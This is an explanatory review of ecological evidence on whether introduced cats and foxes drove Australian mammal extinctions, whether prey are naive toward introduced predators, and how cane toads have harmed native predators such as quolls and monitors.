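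They suggest that cats had already wiped out some populations before foxes arrived. This may be true, but then foxes did not cause those losses. Their other explanation is that foxes killed off their prey too quickly for the records to show a gap. They cite Short, who found that bettongs disappeared from each district of New South Wales within five years of the fox's arrival. *Burrowing bettong*, one of the species summaries that accompany Wallach and Lundgren's paper, objects that Short's evidence was bounty payments, which may not reflect how common bettongs were or which species people killed.

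Cats were probably present before nearly all the losses, as they must have been if they caused them. But in many places settlers, livestock and new patterns of burning were also present before the losses, so timing alone can't separate the effect of cats from the effects of these other changes.

### Rain and ineffective baiting

Woinarski and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect fewer native mammals where cats and foxes are common. In the deserts, rain brings more food, so native mammals and their predators increase together. Cats may also be scarce in places where they have already eaten most of the prey. The most vulnerable species are extinct, so they cannot appear in the data.

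These are good reasons not to read much into the missing correlation with cats. They also make the negative correlation with foxes more impressive, because richer habitats should have more of both foxes and prey. But correlations cannot test the hypothesis very well if it is compatible with a positive one, a negative one or none.

Studies of predator control have a similar problem, because poisoning does not always reduce the number of predators. *Baiting foxes can make feral cats even more 'brazen'* (Rees and Hradsky, 2024) describes experiments that used 3,667 cameras to study how cats respond to fox control. The University of Melbourne's *Victoria’s feral cats move in for the kill* reports that cat densities were often higher, by up to 3.7 times, where managers had baited foxes. Native mammals might therefore gain nothing from fox baiting even if both predators harm them.

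Wallach and Lundgren make nearly the same point when they discount studies that report baiting but not fox numbers. Yet they also count about a third of these studies against the hypothesis because native mammals did not consistently do better with baiting. If baiting is an unreliable measure of predator numbers, these results are weak evidence too. The recoveries in Western Australia would also be more convincing with fox counts.

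In 1995, a rabbit virus escaped and killed a large share of Australia's rabbits, which provided an accidental test of how cats and foxes affect native mammals. Cats and foxes declined because they had less to eat, and some threatened desert mammals then became more common and widespread. However, fewer rabbits also meant less grazing, so the decline in predators may not explain the whole recovery.

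### Fenced havens as evidence

Australia now has 140 havens without cats or foxes, on islands and in fenced reserves. They cover 3,761 square kilometres, about 0.05% of the country, and hold 250 populations of 27 species that are highly vulnerable to these predators. Woinarski and colleagues report that populations of the most threatened mammals grew by an average of 680% between 2000 and 2017 where managers controlled the predators effectively, while populations exposed to the predators fell by an average of 80%.

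The Biodiversity Council describes the growth as almost sevenfold, but a 680% increase is nearly eightfold. Many haven populations started small and could easily grow by a large percentage, so the contrast with exposed populations matters more than the exact figure.

The Council also says that Wallach and Lundgren ignored the havens, but they discussed them and argued that havens differ from other land in more ways than the absence of cats and foxes. This objection is fair, since the fence at Arid Recovery, a reserve in South Australia, also keeps out rabbits, for example. Wallach and Lundgren added that prey also increase when people fence out native predators. This shows that many kinds of predators can suppress prey, but it is not evidence that cats and foxes do not.

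Stronger evidence comes from foxes breaking into fenced reserves. The burrowing bettong once lived across more than a million square kilometres of the mainland, and its abandoned burrows are still visible in satellite images. Reintroductions there have succeeded only in fenced areas with no foxes and few or no cats. Foxes that broke into some of these reserves quickly killed 36% to 77% of the bettongs. In another case, 66 bettongs disappeared from part of a reserve shortly after a fox got in. The habitat had not changed, so the fox is by far the most likely cause.

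Wallach and Lundgren also found a case where native plains rats could cross a fence but cats and foxes could not. The rats were common inside the fence and abruptly became rare outside it. Wallach and Lundgren agree that the predators were evidently responsible, but they do not think one site can explain why a whole species is threatened.

They dismiss failed releases as evidence altogether, arguing that the fate of released animals does not show why wild populations died out. Woinarski and colleagues reply that the best available test is to remove a suspected cause and see whether the species recovers. Some releases come close to a full experiment, since the same species flourished inside a fence and failed in similar habitat outside it.

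The reply has the better argument, although released animals are an imperfect guide to the past. Bettongs from islands or fenced reserves may have lost some of their wariness, as the quolls on the islands off Arnhem Land did, so foxes may kill them more easily than they killed mainland bettongs a century ago. The havens show that cats and foxes now prevent many threatened mammals from recovering, so they probably also caused many of the original losses.

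Predation by cats and foxes fits the body sizes of the lost species, their survival on islands and their recovery in havens better than any other known cause. Cats and foxes were very probably a major cause of many of the 31 extinctions that Woinarski and colleagues do not attribute to something else. Fires, grazing and the killing of dingoes probably made the predation worse, as dingoes may suppress cats and foxes. But Wallach and Lundgren are right that the evidence for most individual species is thin and that some scientists have overstated it.

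They do not seem to have published a formal answer to the reply. The abstract of the one later article credited to them, *Reigning cats and foxes* (2026), repeats their critics' case. The Biodiversity Council's *Denialism doesn’t change the reality that roaming pet cats are a scourge* (2026), which 98 people and 34 organisations signed, again names cats and foxes as the major cause. But it concerns a separate dispute over pet cats and offers no new evidence on the extinctions.

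### Was naivety the reason?

Predators can drive prey to extinction whether or not the prey are naive. Suppose a native mammal population would grow by a fraction r each year without introduced predators. Each predator per square kilometre kills a fraction a of the population per year, and there are P predators per square kilometre. The population then shrinks when:

aP > r

Naivety increases *a* because more encounters end in a kill. Rabbits increase *P* by feeding the predators, and slow breeding reduces *r*. Suppose, for illustration, that *r* = 0.4, *a* = 0.1 and *P* = 3. The predators kill 30% of the prey each year, so the prey population still grows. If naivety doubles *a*, they kill 60% and the population shrinks. It would shrink just as fast if the prey were perfectly wary and rabbits doubled the number of predators, so we can't tell from the extinction alone which of these happened.

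Wallach and Lundgren treat the lack of evidence for naivety as a weakness in the case against cats and foxes. They point out that Australian mammals had long lived with dingoes, quolls and eagles, and that in experiments the mammals respond to the scent of foxes. If they are right, it is harder to explain why cats and foxes did more damage than native predators, but that would not show that cats and foxes did less damage.

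Wallach and Lundgren also argue that predators usually switch to other prey when one species becomes rare, which would give the last survivors a better chance. But foxes killed some of the bettongs when rabbits were 700 times as common, so foxes do not always switch.

The reply addresses three of Wallach and Lundgren's premises but not naivety, although its authors include Carthey and Dickman, who helped develop the theory. In the press release, their co-author Katherine Moseby says that many native animals are "quite defenceless" because they did not evolve with such predators. She also says that most breed too slowly to replace their losses. *Discounting multiple benefits of cat containment by reframing them as trade-offs* (2026) still treats it as settled that animals are naive where there are no native small cats.

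The timing of the losses only partly fits naivety. If naivety were the main cause, the worst damage should come soon after a predator arrives, before the survivors can learn or evolve. Bettongs may have disappeared that quickly after foxes reached New South Wales. But the last records of native mammals came an average of 41 years after cats arrived, and the true extinctions came later still. Wallach and Lundgren also found eight species with populations that had apparently lived alongside cats or foxes for more than a century. However, cats may have taken decades to become numerous, in which case we can infer little about naivety from the delay.

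Cox and Lima's idea that prey are naive toward unfamiliar families of predator does not fit the evidence neatly either. Foxes belong to the same family as dingoes, whereas Australia had no native cats, so prey should have been more naive toward cats. Yet the data on abundance implicate foxes more clearly.

According to Wallach and Lundgren, the eastern barred bandicoot survived on the mainland for over 150 years after cats arrived, and it still lives with them in Tasmania, which has no foxes. Conservationists have also established it on Victorian islands that have few cats and no foxes. The bandicoot can evidently survive some predation by cats, but this could be because it recognises them, breeds quickly enough or has thick cover to hide in.

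## Do introduced predators do more harm than native ones, and is naivety the reason?

If naivety explains the damage that introduced predators do, these predators must reduce prey populations more than native predators do, and prey must respond to them less effectively. Nobody can test this on Australia's extinct mammals, but biologists have pooled hundreds of experiments on living prey. The resulting meta-analyses mostly support the first claim. They also suggest that many aquatic prey are naive toward introduced predators, but they find little sign of naivety in small land mammals.

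### Harm to prey populations

Salo, Korpimäki and colleagues (2007) made the best-known comparison in *Alien predators are more dangerous than native predators to prey populations*. They pooled 45 replicated and 35 unreplicated field experiments in which researchers changed the number of predatory mammals or birds and recorded how native prey responded. Introduced predators had about twice the impact of native ones.

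Salo (2009), in *On lethal and nonlethal impacts of native, alien and intraguild predators*, explains that the analysis used two measures. The simpler one divides the amount of prey where predators are scarce by the amount where they are common. The other, Hedges' d, is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations, and it requires replicated experiments. As benchmarks for black rats, Smith and colleagues used Hedges' d ranges of 0.400 to 0.910 for native predators and 1.224 to 3.046 for introduced ones. If these were simple ratios, the native figures would mean that prey became scarcer when predators were removed.

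If prey numbers follow a bell curve, the range for native predators means that an average site with few predators has more prey than 66% to 82% of sites with many predators. For introduced predators, the figure is 89% to 99.9%. These percentages do not show how many more animals there are, because a difference of one standard deviation could mean twice as many animals where sites vary a lot, but only 10% more where they are similar. The midpoints of the two ranges differ more than threefold, so the reported doubling probably refers to the simpler ratio.

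The result depends heavily on Australia, which supplied about half the data. Salo and colleagues expected introduced predators to do the most harm on islands, but they found the strongest effects on mainlands. All their mainland experiments on introduced predators took place in Australia, so this finding is weak evidence about other continents.

Prey naivety is one possible reason for the large Australian effects, but researchers there may also have removed predators more thoroughly than researchers elsewhere, which would make foxes and cats look more harmful by comparison. Many plants in Western Australia naturally contain the poison 1080, and many native plant-eaters tolerate it, so managers can poison foxes cheaply with less risk to other animals. In a wider set of 113 experiments, Salo found that prey benefited 1.6 times as much where researchers had evidence that their methods changed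 predator numbers.

In the same 113 experiments, removing a single native predator species sometimes did not help the prey, but removing several did. Removing just one introduced predator species had a large effect. When one native predator disappears, others may eat the prey it would have taken, whereas an introduced predator may have no such substitute. This complicates the comparison, because removal experiments partly measure how replaceable a predator is.

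This problem also affects a British review by Holt, Davies and colleagues (2008), *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Predation on Animal Prey Abundance*. They found that prey, nearly all of them birds, were 1.6 times as abundant without predators. Introduced mammals such as American mink had a clear effect, and native predatory birds did not. But six of the seven cases involving predatory birds came from one study in which foxes remained at large, and the foxes may have eaten the prey that the birds would have taken. All the native predators studied singly were birds and all the introduced ones were mammals, so the review cannot separate the effect of origin from that of animal type. Prey increased most, almost threefold, where people controlled several predators at once, including foxes and crows.

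Paolucci, MacIsaac and Ricciardi (2013), in *Origin matters*, extended the comparison to lakes, rivers and the sea, and to animals that eat plants. From 62 studies published in 2010 and 2011, they calculated that introduced consumers had 2.4 times the effect of native ones. This does not mean that they ate 2.4 times as much. The researchers used the natural logarithm of a ratio:

R = ln(prey with the consumer / prey without it)

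On continents, for example, R averaged −0.895 for introduced consumers and −0.315 for native ones, which correspond to prey reductions of 59% and 27%. The effect of introduced consumers was therefore 2.8 times as large as that of native ones on the logarithmic scale, but only 2.2 times as large in percentages.

When Paolucci and colleagues excluded field surveys and analysed only experiments, the reductions were 64% and 41%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.10). Only three of their studies measured native and introduced consumers in the same place. Most of the introduced consumers were vertebrates and most of the native ones were invertebrates. This imbalance probably did not create the result, because the introduced invertebrates did slightly more damage than the introduced vertebrates. Introduced consumers were no more harmful on islands and in fresh water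 than on continents and in the sea. Paolucci and colleagues suggested that naivety explains the extra harm, but their analysis did not test this.

A predator's effect can also depend on which other predators it keeps away. *Not all predators are equal*, a meta-analysis of predator control in Australia, reports that removing foxes strongly benefited mammals on the ground and in trees, but killing dingoes reduced the numbers of the smallest native mammals (under 30 grams). This may be because foxes increased after the dingoes were killed, but the estimate for foxes was very uncertain.

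Introduced predators probably cause more harm on average than native ones, and the evidence is strongest for foxes in Australia. The size of the difference is uncertain because researchers have seldom compared the two in similar cases.

### Do introduced species simply eat more?

An introduced predator could do more damage because each individual has a larger appetite. Faria, Cuthbert and colleagues (2025), in *Non-native species have higher consumption rates than their native counterparts*, tested this with 125 pairs of introduced and native animals that ate the same food, mostly in laboratories. They compared functional responses, which describe how much one animal eats as food becomes more plentiful. A common form is:

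E = aN / (1 + ahN)

Here E is the number of prey eaten per hour, N is prey density, a is the attack rate and h is the time needed to catch, eat and digest one prey animal. When prey are scarce, E is roughly aN, so the attack rate matters most. When prey are abundant, E levels off at 1/h, because the predator is always handling the last animal it caught.

Introduced species had higher maximum consumption rates than native ones. The abstract gives the difference as 70%, but the pooled estimate corresponds to about 33%, with a 95% range of 11% to 60%. Introduced species' attack rates were about 23% higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

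Naive prey should be easier to find and catch, which would raise the attack rate. Naivety would have less effect on the maximum rate, since it does not help a predator digest its food. The results therefore fit larger appetites somewhat better than naivety, although prey that do not struggle could also shorten the time each kill takes. If unfamiliarity were the cause, species whose genus was new to the area should also have consumed more, but the analysis did not find this. The difference was larger for species that shared a genus with a native one, but only about eight comparisons were of this kind.

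Most of the pairs were freshwater fish or crustaceans, so appetite may not explain much of the harm done by foxes and cats. The experiments also measured how much a single animal eats, so they leave out the high population densities that *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté* gives as a main reason for the damage. If each introduced predator ate 33% more than a native one and there were five times as many of them, they would eat 6.65 times as much in total, even if the prey recognised both equally well.

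### Naive prey in water

*Global determinants of prey naiveté to exotic predators* (Anton, Geraldi and colleagues, 2020) is the broadest analysis of prey behaviour. It shares a lead researcher with the lionfish experiments in the Bahamas and on Guam. Across 40 studies, prey were naive toward introduced predators in the sea and in fresh water, but not on land. This only partly fits Cox and Lima's prediction that naivety would be common in fresh water and rare in the sea.

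Naivety was strongest where the introduced predator had no native relative in the same genus. Individual studies disagree on whether experience with a related predator reduces naivety. Smith and colleagues report that skinks avoided introduced black rats on an island where Pacific rats, a related species, had lived for about 3,000 years. Frank and colleagues report that Pacific island skinks reacted to the smell of Pacific rats but not to that of black rats.

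Anton and colleagues also found that naivety declined with time, and estimated that prey may need about 200 generations to develop a response to an introduced predator. For an animal that breeds at one year old, that is about 200 years, far longer than Atlantic fish have lived with lionfish. But an average across such different animals is a poor guide to any one species.

Many marine snails and bivalves, the group that includes clams and mussels, grow thicker shells or change in other ways when they detect a predator's chemicals in the water. Hollander and Bourdeau (2016), in *Evidence of weaker phenotypic plasticity by prey to novel cues*, pooled 274 measurements of such changes from about 40 papers. The average effect was 1.013 standard deviations for native predators and 0.246 for introduced ones. If the measurements follow a bell curve, an average animal exposed to a native predator shows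 a larger change than 84% of unexposed animals, compared with 60% for one exposed to an introduced predator.

This is good evidence of a weaker response, and shell thickening is easier to interpret than behaviour. But the many measurements cover only three introduced predators, and one of them, the European green crab, accounts for 81% of the tests. The only data on behaviour came from snails, and there were too few to show a difference.

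### Wary mammals on land

Results for land mammals are different. Banks and colleagues examined 94 responses of Australian mammals to signs of predators and found that the mammals consistently recognised foxes, possibly because they had long experience with dingoes. The mammals also reacted to cats, but often by taking risks. Banks and colleagues concluded that a simple failure to recognise introduced predators does not explain the continuing damage.

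*Savviness of prey to introduced predators* (Wallach, Ramp and colleagues, 2022) looked for the same pattern worldwide by pooling 134 experiments from 26 studies, covering 36 species of small mammal. All the animals were wild and already lived alongside the predator. On average, the smell of a predator made prey warier by 0.6 standard deviations, whether or not the two species shared a long history. The 95% range was 0.3 to 0.9 for both groups, so a modest difference between them is still possible.

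How long the prey had lived with an introduced predator made no detectable difference to their wariness, which seems to contradict Anton and colleagues' estimate of 200 generations, but the uncertainty is large. The published range for the change in wariness per generation runs from −0.008 to 0.014 standard deviations. Over 100 generations, wariness could therefore have fallen by 0.8 standard deviations or risen by 1.4, and a rise that large would make indifferent prey very wary.

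Wallach and colleagues classified each predator-prey pair by whether the two had lived together for more than about 500 years. Foxes and European rabbits in Australia count as a native pair because they also live together in Europe. Two of the six predators in the introduced group belong to the family of quolls and Tasmanian devils, which are native to Australia, so their prey must have been the newcomers. This classification is a reasonable way to test whether shared history matters, but it does not always test how native prey respond to introduced predators.

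Larger prey were warier than smaller ones, whatever the predator's origin. Wallach and colleagues suggest this is because predators of the sizes they studied hunt larger prey more often. If so, prey can adjust their behaviour to how dangerous a predator is, even when it is introduced. *Native reptiles alter their foraging in the presence of the olfactory cues* describes this reaction in Australian reptiles, so it is not limited to mammals.

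### Measuring fear by the food left behind

Many of these experiments measured giving-up density, which is the amount of food an animal leaves in a tray. Researchers mix a known quantity of food into sand. The first pieces are easy to find, but each further piece takes longer, and the animal leaves when the remaining food is no longer worth the effort and danger. The more dangerous the place seems, the sooner the animal should leave and the more food will remain.

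Suppose, with invented figures, that a mouse searches a tray of 30 pieces of food and finds 2% of the remaining pieces per minute. In a safe place, it keeps searching until it finds fewer than 0.2 pieces per minute, so it leaves when 10 remain. If it smells a fox and needs at least 0.4 pieces per minute to justify the risk, it leaves when 20 remain. The difference of 10 pieces measures how much the smell frightened it.

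The method is cheap and works at night with nobody present, but hunger and other food nearby also affect when an animal leaves. It works only if the animal eats at the tray, because an animal that quickly carries the food away can empty the tray while spending little time in danger.

### Fox scent on three continents

Wooster and colleagues used such trays to compare prey where foxes are introduced with prey where they are native. They worked in deserts in central Australia, Israel and California's Death Valley, with 30 to 40 trays at each site and a camera at every tray. Foxes and small mammals had lived together for about a century at the Australian sites, and probably for more than 10,000 years at the others.

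Each tray held 30 pieces of peanut in two litres of sand. The animals had two days to get used to the trays, and the researchers then recorded their normal behaviour for two more days. On the last two days, some trays had a fox dropping beside them and others had a dropping from a local plant-eater, such as a camel or donkey. This comparison helps separate fear of foxes from a reaction to any strong animal smell.

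On all three continents, small mammals spent more of their time watching for danger when they smelled a fox. Australian animals also spent less time at the trays, while those in Israel and North America spent more. The Australian animals evidently noticed the scent, and nothing suggests that they were less alarmed by it than the others.

But fox scent did not change how many peanuts the animals ate, even in regions where prey had evolved with foxes. It is unlikely that none of these animals feared foxes, so the amount eaten was probably too insensitive a measure. Cameras showed animals carrying peanuts away, and gerbils in Israel stuffing several pieces into their cheeks before fleeing. The time animals spent on watch is therefore better evidence than the peanut counts.

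The comparison between continents has other weaknesses. Death Valley has no red foxes, so the researchers used droppings from a smaller species, the kit fox, all from one captive male. The Australian trays stood closer together, so one animal was more likely to have visited several of them.

Wooster and colleagues also combined their results with earlier experiments on fox scent, for a total of 80 experiments on 27 species. Small mammals responded to foxes both where foxes were native and where they were introduced, with no statistically significant difference (p = 0.08). The combined result is only partly independent confirmation, because the earlier experiments came from Wallach and colleagues' data.

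### The survivorship problem

Experiments on living prey cannot include the animals that introduced predators have already eliminated. Suppose ten native species meet a new predator and only four recognise it. If five of the six naive species then die out, a researcher who tests the remaining five will find that 80% recognise the predator, although only 40% did when it arrived. The same thing can happen within a species if naive individuals die and wary ones breed.

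Wallach and colleagues chose to study prey that had lived with a predator for some time, to find out whether naivety persists. They accept that prey may be naive at first contact and that this could have contributed to past extinctions. Their evidence therefore counts against long-lasting naivety, but we can infer little from it about what happened when foxes and cats first spread across Australia. They also mention that northern brown bandicoots react more to fox scent in areas with foxes than in areas without them, which suggests that the species was more naive before foxes arrived.

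The species most at risk are also missing from most of the experiments. Only one study of a threatened species met Wallach and colleagues' criteria, and it found that bilbies, long-eared burrowing marsupials, respond to the smell of cats. Banks and colleagues found no difference between threatened and unthreatened Australian mammals, but their sample was small.

The survivorship problem does not fully reconcile the two sets of meta-analyses, however, because the experiments on harm also used survivors. Salo and colleagues found that introduced predators still suppress the remaining prey populations more than native predators do. If the surviving prey are wary, a failure to recognise the predator cannot be the main reason. Other causes could be high predator numbers, the lack of another predator to take the place of an introduced one when it is removed, or ineffective defences. The harm experiments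 may also have involved more vulnerable species than the scent experiments.

### A smell is not an attack

All the experiments in Wallach and colleagues' analysis used scent. Droppings show that a predator passed by at some point, but a mouse that looks up more often after smelling them may still fail to notice a cat waiting in ambush. Wooster and colleagues acknowledge that Australian mammals may be worse than the fox's native prey at avoiding a live fox.

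Researchers can also test responses to predators with sound instead of scent. In *Fear of the human 'super predator' in native marsupials and introduced deer*, McGann, Johnson and colleagues (2024) played recordings of humans, dogs, wolves, Tasmanian devils and sheep to wild animals in Australia. The native marsupials feared humans most. This shows that they can tell dangerous sounds from harmless ones, but humans are a familiar predator because people have hunted in Australia for tens of thousands of years. Like tests with droppings, playing recordings also doesn't show whether an animal would escape a predator that chased it.

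Prey that recognise a predator may still be unable to escape it. Wallach and colleagues argue that most native prey are physically able to escape introduced predators, and cite 1988 research that found marsupials are fast. Speed helps against a fox that gives chase, but less against a cat that strikes from a few metres away, and not at all against a predator that takes young from a nest. None of these meta-analyses measured how often prey survive an attack, so they cannot show whether wary prey are safer.

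## Why did cane toads kill so many Australian predators?

The cane toad is a large amphibian from Central and South America with powerful poison in its skin. People released it in Australia in 1935, and many of the native animals that tried to eat it died. This reverses the usual roles in an invasion, where an introduced predator such as the fox hunts naive prey such as the bandicoot. The toad is the prey, and it does most of its damage when naive native predators attack it.

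### A failed remedy for beetles

In the early twentieth century, beetle larvae were eating the roots of Queensland's sugar cane, and reports from Puerto Rico suggested that toads could control them. PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia* describes how the entomologist Reginald Mungomery caught 102 toads in Hawaii in June 1935 and took them to a research farm near Cairns, where they bred. In August, the sugar industry's research bureau released 2,400 toads. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Introduction of cane toads*, the bureau had not studied the likely effects on other wildlife or checked that the toads would eat the beetles. Another entomologist, Walter Froggatt, warned that the toad could become as great a pest as the rabbit. He persuaded the federal Health Department to ban further releases, but the prime minister lifted the ban in 1936.

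In *A famous failure*, Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown (2020) found that sugar production did not increase significantly after the toads' release. They suggest that the toads ate ants that preyed on the beetles, poisoned lizards that did the same, and made crop-eating rodents more common.

A female toad can lay up to 30,000 eggs at a time, so native predators would have to eat very many to make toads scarce. Toads now occupy more than 1.2 million square kilometres, according to *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist*. They spread slowly south along the coast but quickly west through the tropics, and reached Western Australia in 2009. DBCA, the state's conservation department, reports that they advance there by about 50 kilometres a year.

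*New study reveals devastating impact of cane toads approaching the Pilbara* (Thomas, 2025) reports a forecast that toads will reach the Pilbara, a dry region further south-west, within 10 to 20 years and threaten 25 native species there. A project to stop them with modified water troughs received final funding and approval in November 2026, according to 6PR's *Simple plumbing fix to halt the WA cane toad invasion* (2026).

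### How the poison works

A cane toad stores most of its poison in two large glands behind its head, and has smaller glands on its back and limbs. It oozes poison when stressed, and a predator that bites the glands gets a dose in its mouth. The main poisons are bufadienolides, a group of steroids that act on the heart.

The outer membranes of animal cells contain proteins called sodium-potassium pumps, which move sodium out of the cell and potassium in. According to *Defence mitigation by predators of chemically defended prey*, bufadienolides bind to the outside of the pump and disable it. Sodium then builds up inside the cell. Heart muscle cells need less sodium inside than outside to get rid of calcium, so calcium builds up too. Calcium makes muscle contract, so the heart at first beats more forcefully. Too much of the poison then disturbs the heart's rhythm, which can stop it from pumping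 blood, according to *From Chemical Defense to Drug Discovery*.

Most Australian predators die within minutes of trying to eat a toad, according to *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*. These predators die too quickly to learn to avoid toads.

### Why larger toads are deadlier

Llewelyn, Bell and colleagues report in *Ontogenetic shifts in a prey's chemical defences influence feeding responses* that a toad's toxin levels fall between the egg stage and metamorphosis, when the tadpole becomes a tiny toad, and then rise as the toad grows. A tiny toad may only make a predator sick, but an adult can kill it.

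The danger also depends on the predator's size. Suppose a toad of weight m carries an amount of poison cm, and a predator of weight M dies if it absorbs more than LM. If the predator swallows all the poison, the toad is fatal when:

m > (L/c)M

If L/c were 1/50, for example, a toad weighing more than 10 grams would kill a 500-gram quoll, and one weighing more than 100 grams would kill a 5-kilogram lizard. Large cane toads weigh over 500 grams. A large predator can survive a bigger toad than a small predator can, but it is also more likely to attack a big toad.

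Snakes swallow their prey whole, so the width of a snake's head limits the size of toad it can eat, and therefore the dose of poison. In *Assessing the potential impact of cane toads on Australian snakes*, Phillips, Brown and Shine (2003) estimated that seven of the ten snake species they tested could easily swallow a fatal dose in one meal. The swamp snake had little resistance to the poison, but its head was too small for it to swallow a large toad.

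The invasion front is especially dangerous. The first toads to arrive are usually large, according to DBCA, and the predators there have never met a toad.

### Neither avoidance nor resistance

Australia has no native toads, and *Choosy cannibals* reports that no native Australian animal produces bufadienolides. Predators that ate frogs therefore had no reason to avoid a large, slow animal that resembled one. This is the first level of naivety, in which an animal does not recognise the danger.

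Most of these predators also lacked resistance. *Isolation breeds naivety* (Ujvari, Mun et al., 2013) examined the sodium-potassium pump in monitors, the family of lizards that Australians call goannas. Monitors in Asia and Africa live alongside toads and resist their poison. All 11 Australian species in the study had a version of the pump gene that differed at four positions in the DNA, changing 3 of the 12 amino acids in the part of the pump that the poison targets. Human kidney cells given the Australian version were about 3,000 times less resistant to one of the toad's poisons than cells given the resistant version. This shows that a very small genetic change can remove most of the protection, although results from cells in a dish can't tell us how much more poison a live Asian monitor could survive.

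According to Discover magazine, the ancestors of Australia's monitors probably had this protection when they arrived from Asia and lost it over 15 to 25 million years without toads. In that respect, the monitors resemble island animals that lost their fear of predators.

Ancestry also helps explain which predators coped. Llewelyn, Choyce and colleagues (2018) report in *Behavioural responses of an Australian colubrid snake (Dendrelaphis punctulatus)* that predators whose ancestors came from Asia more recently tend to resist the poison and have fared better. Keelbacks and slatey-grey snakes, for example, were up to 85 times as resistant as the other snakes that Phillips and colleagues tested.

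Smaller differences in resistance may not matter much, because a snake that tolerates slightly more poison than others will still die if a toad carries several times the fatal dose. In *Predator behaviour and morphology mediates the impact*, researchers studied death adders, venomous snakes that ambush their prey, in the laboratory and by radio tracking. Toads killed 48% of them. Snakes with slightly more resistance were hardly more likely to survive in the wild, but those that had refused to attack toads in the laboratory were much more likely to survive, as were small snakes with relatively small heads.

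### Quolls in two gorges

The northern quoll, the small marsupial that lost its wariness on predator-free islands, hunts and eats toads. Doody, McHenry and colleagues (2021), in *Impacts of invasive cane toads on an Endangered marsupial predator*, monitored quolls with automatic cameras in two gorges in Western Australia's Kimberley region. They began two years before toads arrived and continued for five years. They counted quoll appearances per 100 trap-nights (a trap-night is one camera running for one night).

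In Emma Gorge, the average fell from 1.39 detections per 100 trap-nights before the toads arrived to zero afterwards. In El Questro Gorge, 17 kilometres away, it fell from 2.71 to 0.81.

The El Questro figures understate the collapse because they count the whole 2012–13 season as "after" the invasion. The cameras there recorded no toads until January 2013, and quolls were common for most of that season. The raw counts show 125 quoll detections in 2,609 trap-nights up to the end of that season, but only one in 1,025 trap-nights over the next two years, a 98% fall in the detection rate. The paper's table lists one late detection but its text reports three, which would make the fall 94%.

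The researchers could identify individual quolls by their unique spot patterns. The number of individuals fell along with the number of detections, which suggests that quolls were not appearing less often just because they had become less active.

One camera in El Questro Gorge photographed at least 16 different quolls a total of 49 times between late June 2012 and 15 January 2013. It photographed its first toad on 20 January and recorded no more quolls, although it ran until 19 April. At the earlier rate, it would have recorded about 23 more quoll visits in those three months.

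Toads reached both gorges, so the study had no true comparison site. However, they arrived at El Questro about six months later than at Emma Gorge, which partly makes up for this. Quolls were most numerous in El Questro in the season they disappeared from Emma Gorge, so drought or another regional problem is an unlikely cause. Doody and his co-authors report that no fires coincided with the declines, and that cats and dingoes seemed rare before and after. They could not rule out disease.

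The evidence from Emma Gorge is weaker. No more than six quolls were identified on camera there in any one season, and the cameras recorded toads only nine times in the season when the quolls disappeared. But the cameras detected animals at night by their heat, so they may have missed many of the cold-blooded toads.

### Monitors at 45 sites

The gorge study covers only roughly the first two years after toads arrived. *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads (Rhinella marina)* (Pettit, Crowther and colleagues, 2021) looked for longer-lasting effects by comparing places that toads had reached at different times. The researchers counted yellow-spotted monitors at 24 sites across the tropical north and lace monitors at 21 sites along the east coast, using searches and baited cameras. Both are large predators that eat many kinds of prey. Some sites had no toads, while others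 had had them for up to 80 years.

Yellow-spotted monitors were much rarer wherever toads had arrived. The monitors showed no sign of recovery at most sites, even after decades. Lace monitors were about as common with toads as without them, except at sites that toads had occupied for an intermediate period, where the monitors were scarcer for no clear reason.

The method assumes that the sites were similar before toads arrived, which nobody can check for the sites toads reached first. But earlier studies had followed yellow-spotted monitors at single sites and found declines of more than 90% after toads arrived. Fewer monitors died where researchers had trained them to avoid toads, which supports the view that toads caused the declines.

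Resistance probably does not explain why lace monitors did better than yellow-spotted monitors, since all the Australian monitors that Ujvari and her co-authors tested had the same vulnerable pump. Pettit and colleagues propose other reasons, including where the two species hunt. Yellow-spotted monitors hunt beside water, where toads gather in the long tropical dry season. Lace monitors live in forests, often far from water, and find some of their food in trees, where toads are rare.

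The other reason is that lace monitors have more to eat besides toads. The researchers recorded an average of 1.7 small mammals per survey on the east coast but only 0.14 in the north, where mammals have declined severely. Several of the places where yellow-spotted monitors remain common despite toads also have plenty of other food. One is near a fish farm, two are beaches where turtles lay eggs, and another has many keelback snakes.

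However, yellow-spotted monitors were also common at north-western sites without toads where the researchers found few small mammals. The explanation could still hold, because a shortage of mammals might become deadly only when monitors can eat toads instead. But mammals were so scarce at all the northern sites that the survey could not test whether monitors survived better where mammals were more common. The survey also compared only two species, which differ in habitat, climate and food supply, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

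Freshwater crocodiles provide some support for both. *Taking the bait* reports that toads caused significant declines in some crocodile populations and hardly affected others. In the dry season, crocodiles crowd into shrinking pools, and hunger may drive some of them onto land, where they meet more toads.

### Predators that escaped serious harm

Shine (2010) reviewed the research in *The ecological impact of invasive cane toads (Bufo marinus) in Australia* and concluded that toads harm native wildlife mainly by poisoning frog-eating predators that try to eat them. The most vulnerable are large predators that share the toads' habitat, have no resistance to the poison and do not quickly learn to avoid toads. But at the time of the review, toads had not driven any native species to extinction. Many birds and rodents tolerate the poison, and some other predators are reluctant to eat toads, either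 by instinct or because they have learned not to.

Shine also found that some badly affected species recover within a few decades. He and Pettit later found that yellow-spotted monitors have not done so at most sites.

It is hard to predict which species will suffer. Phillips and his co-authors estimated in 2003 that toads threatened about 30% of Australia's land snakes, based on what the snakes ate, how much poison they could tolerate and how large a toad they could swallow. *The ecological impact of invasive cane toads on tropical snakes* (Brown, Phillips and Shine, 2011) tested the prediction with more than 3,600 night surveys of snakes and lizards on a northern floodplain, over 11 and a half years that included the toads' arrival. Most species were as common as before, and some that the researchers had expected to decline became more common.

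One of these was the death adder, yet the study that tracked death adders also reported that their population had fallen by more than 89% around the time toads arrived. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the effect varies greatly between places or years. Brown and colleagues suggest that unusual weather and the loss of monitors, which eat snakes, affected most snakes on the floodplain more than the toads' poison did.

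### Effects on other animals

When toads kill a predator, its prey may benefit. *Invasive toads shift predator–prey densities in animal communities by removing top predators* (Doody, Soanes and colleagues, 2015) found that water monitors declined by almost half over five years as toads invaded. Over the same period, the fledging success of crimson finches, a measure of how many young survive to leave the nest, rose from 55% to 81%. The failure rate therefore fell by 58%, from 45% to 19%. This is somewhat more than the decline in monitors, so something else may also have helped the finches.

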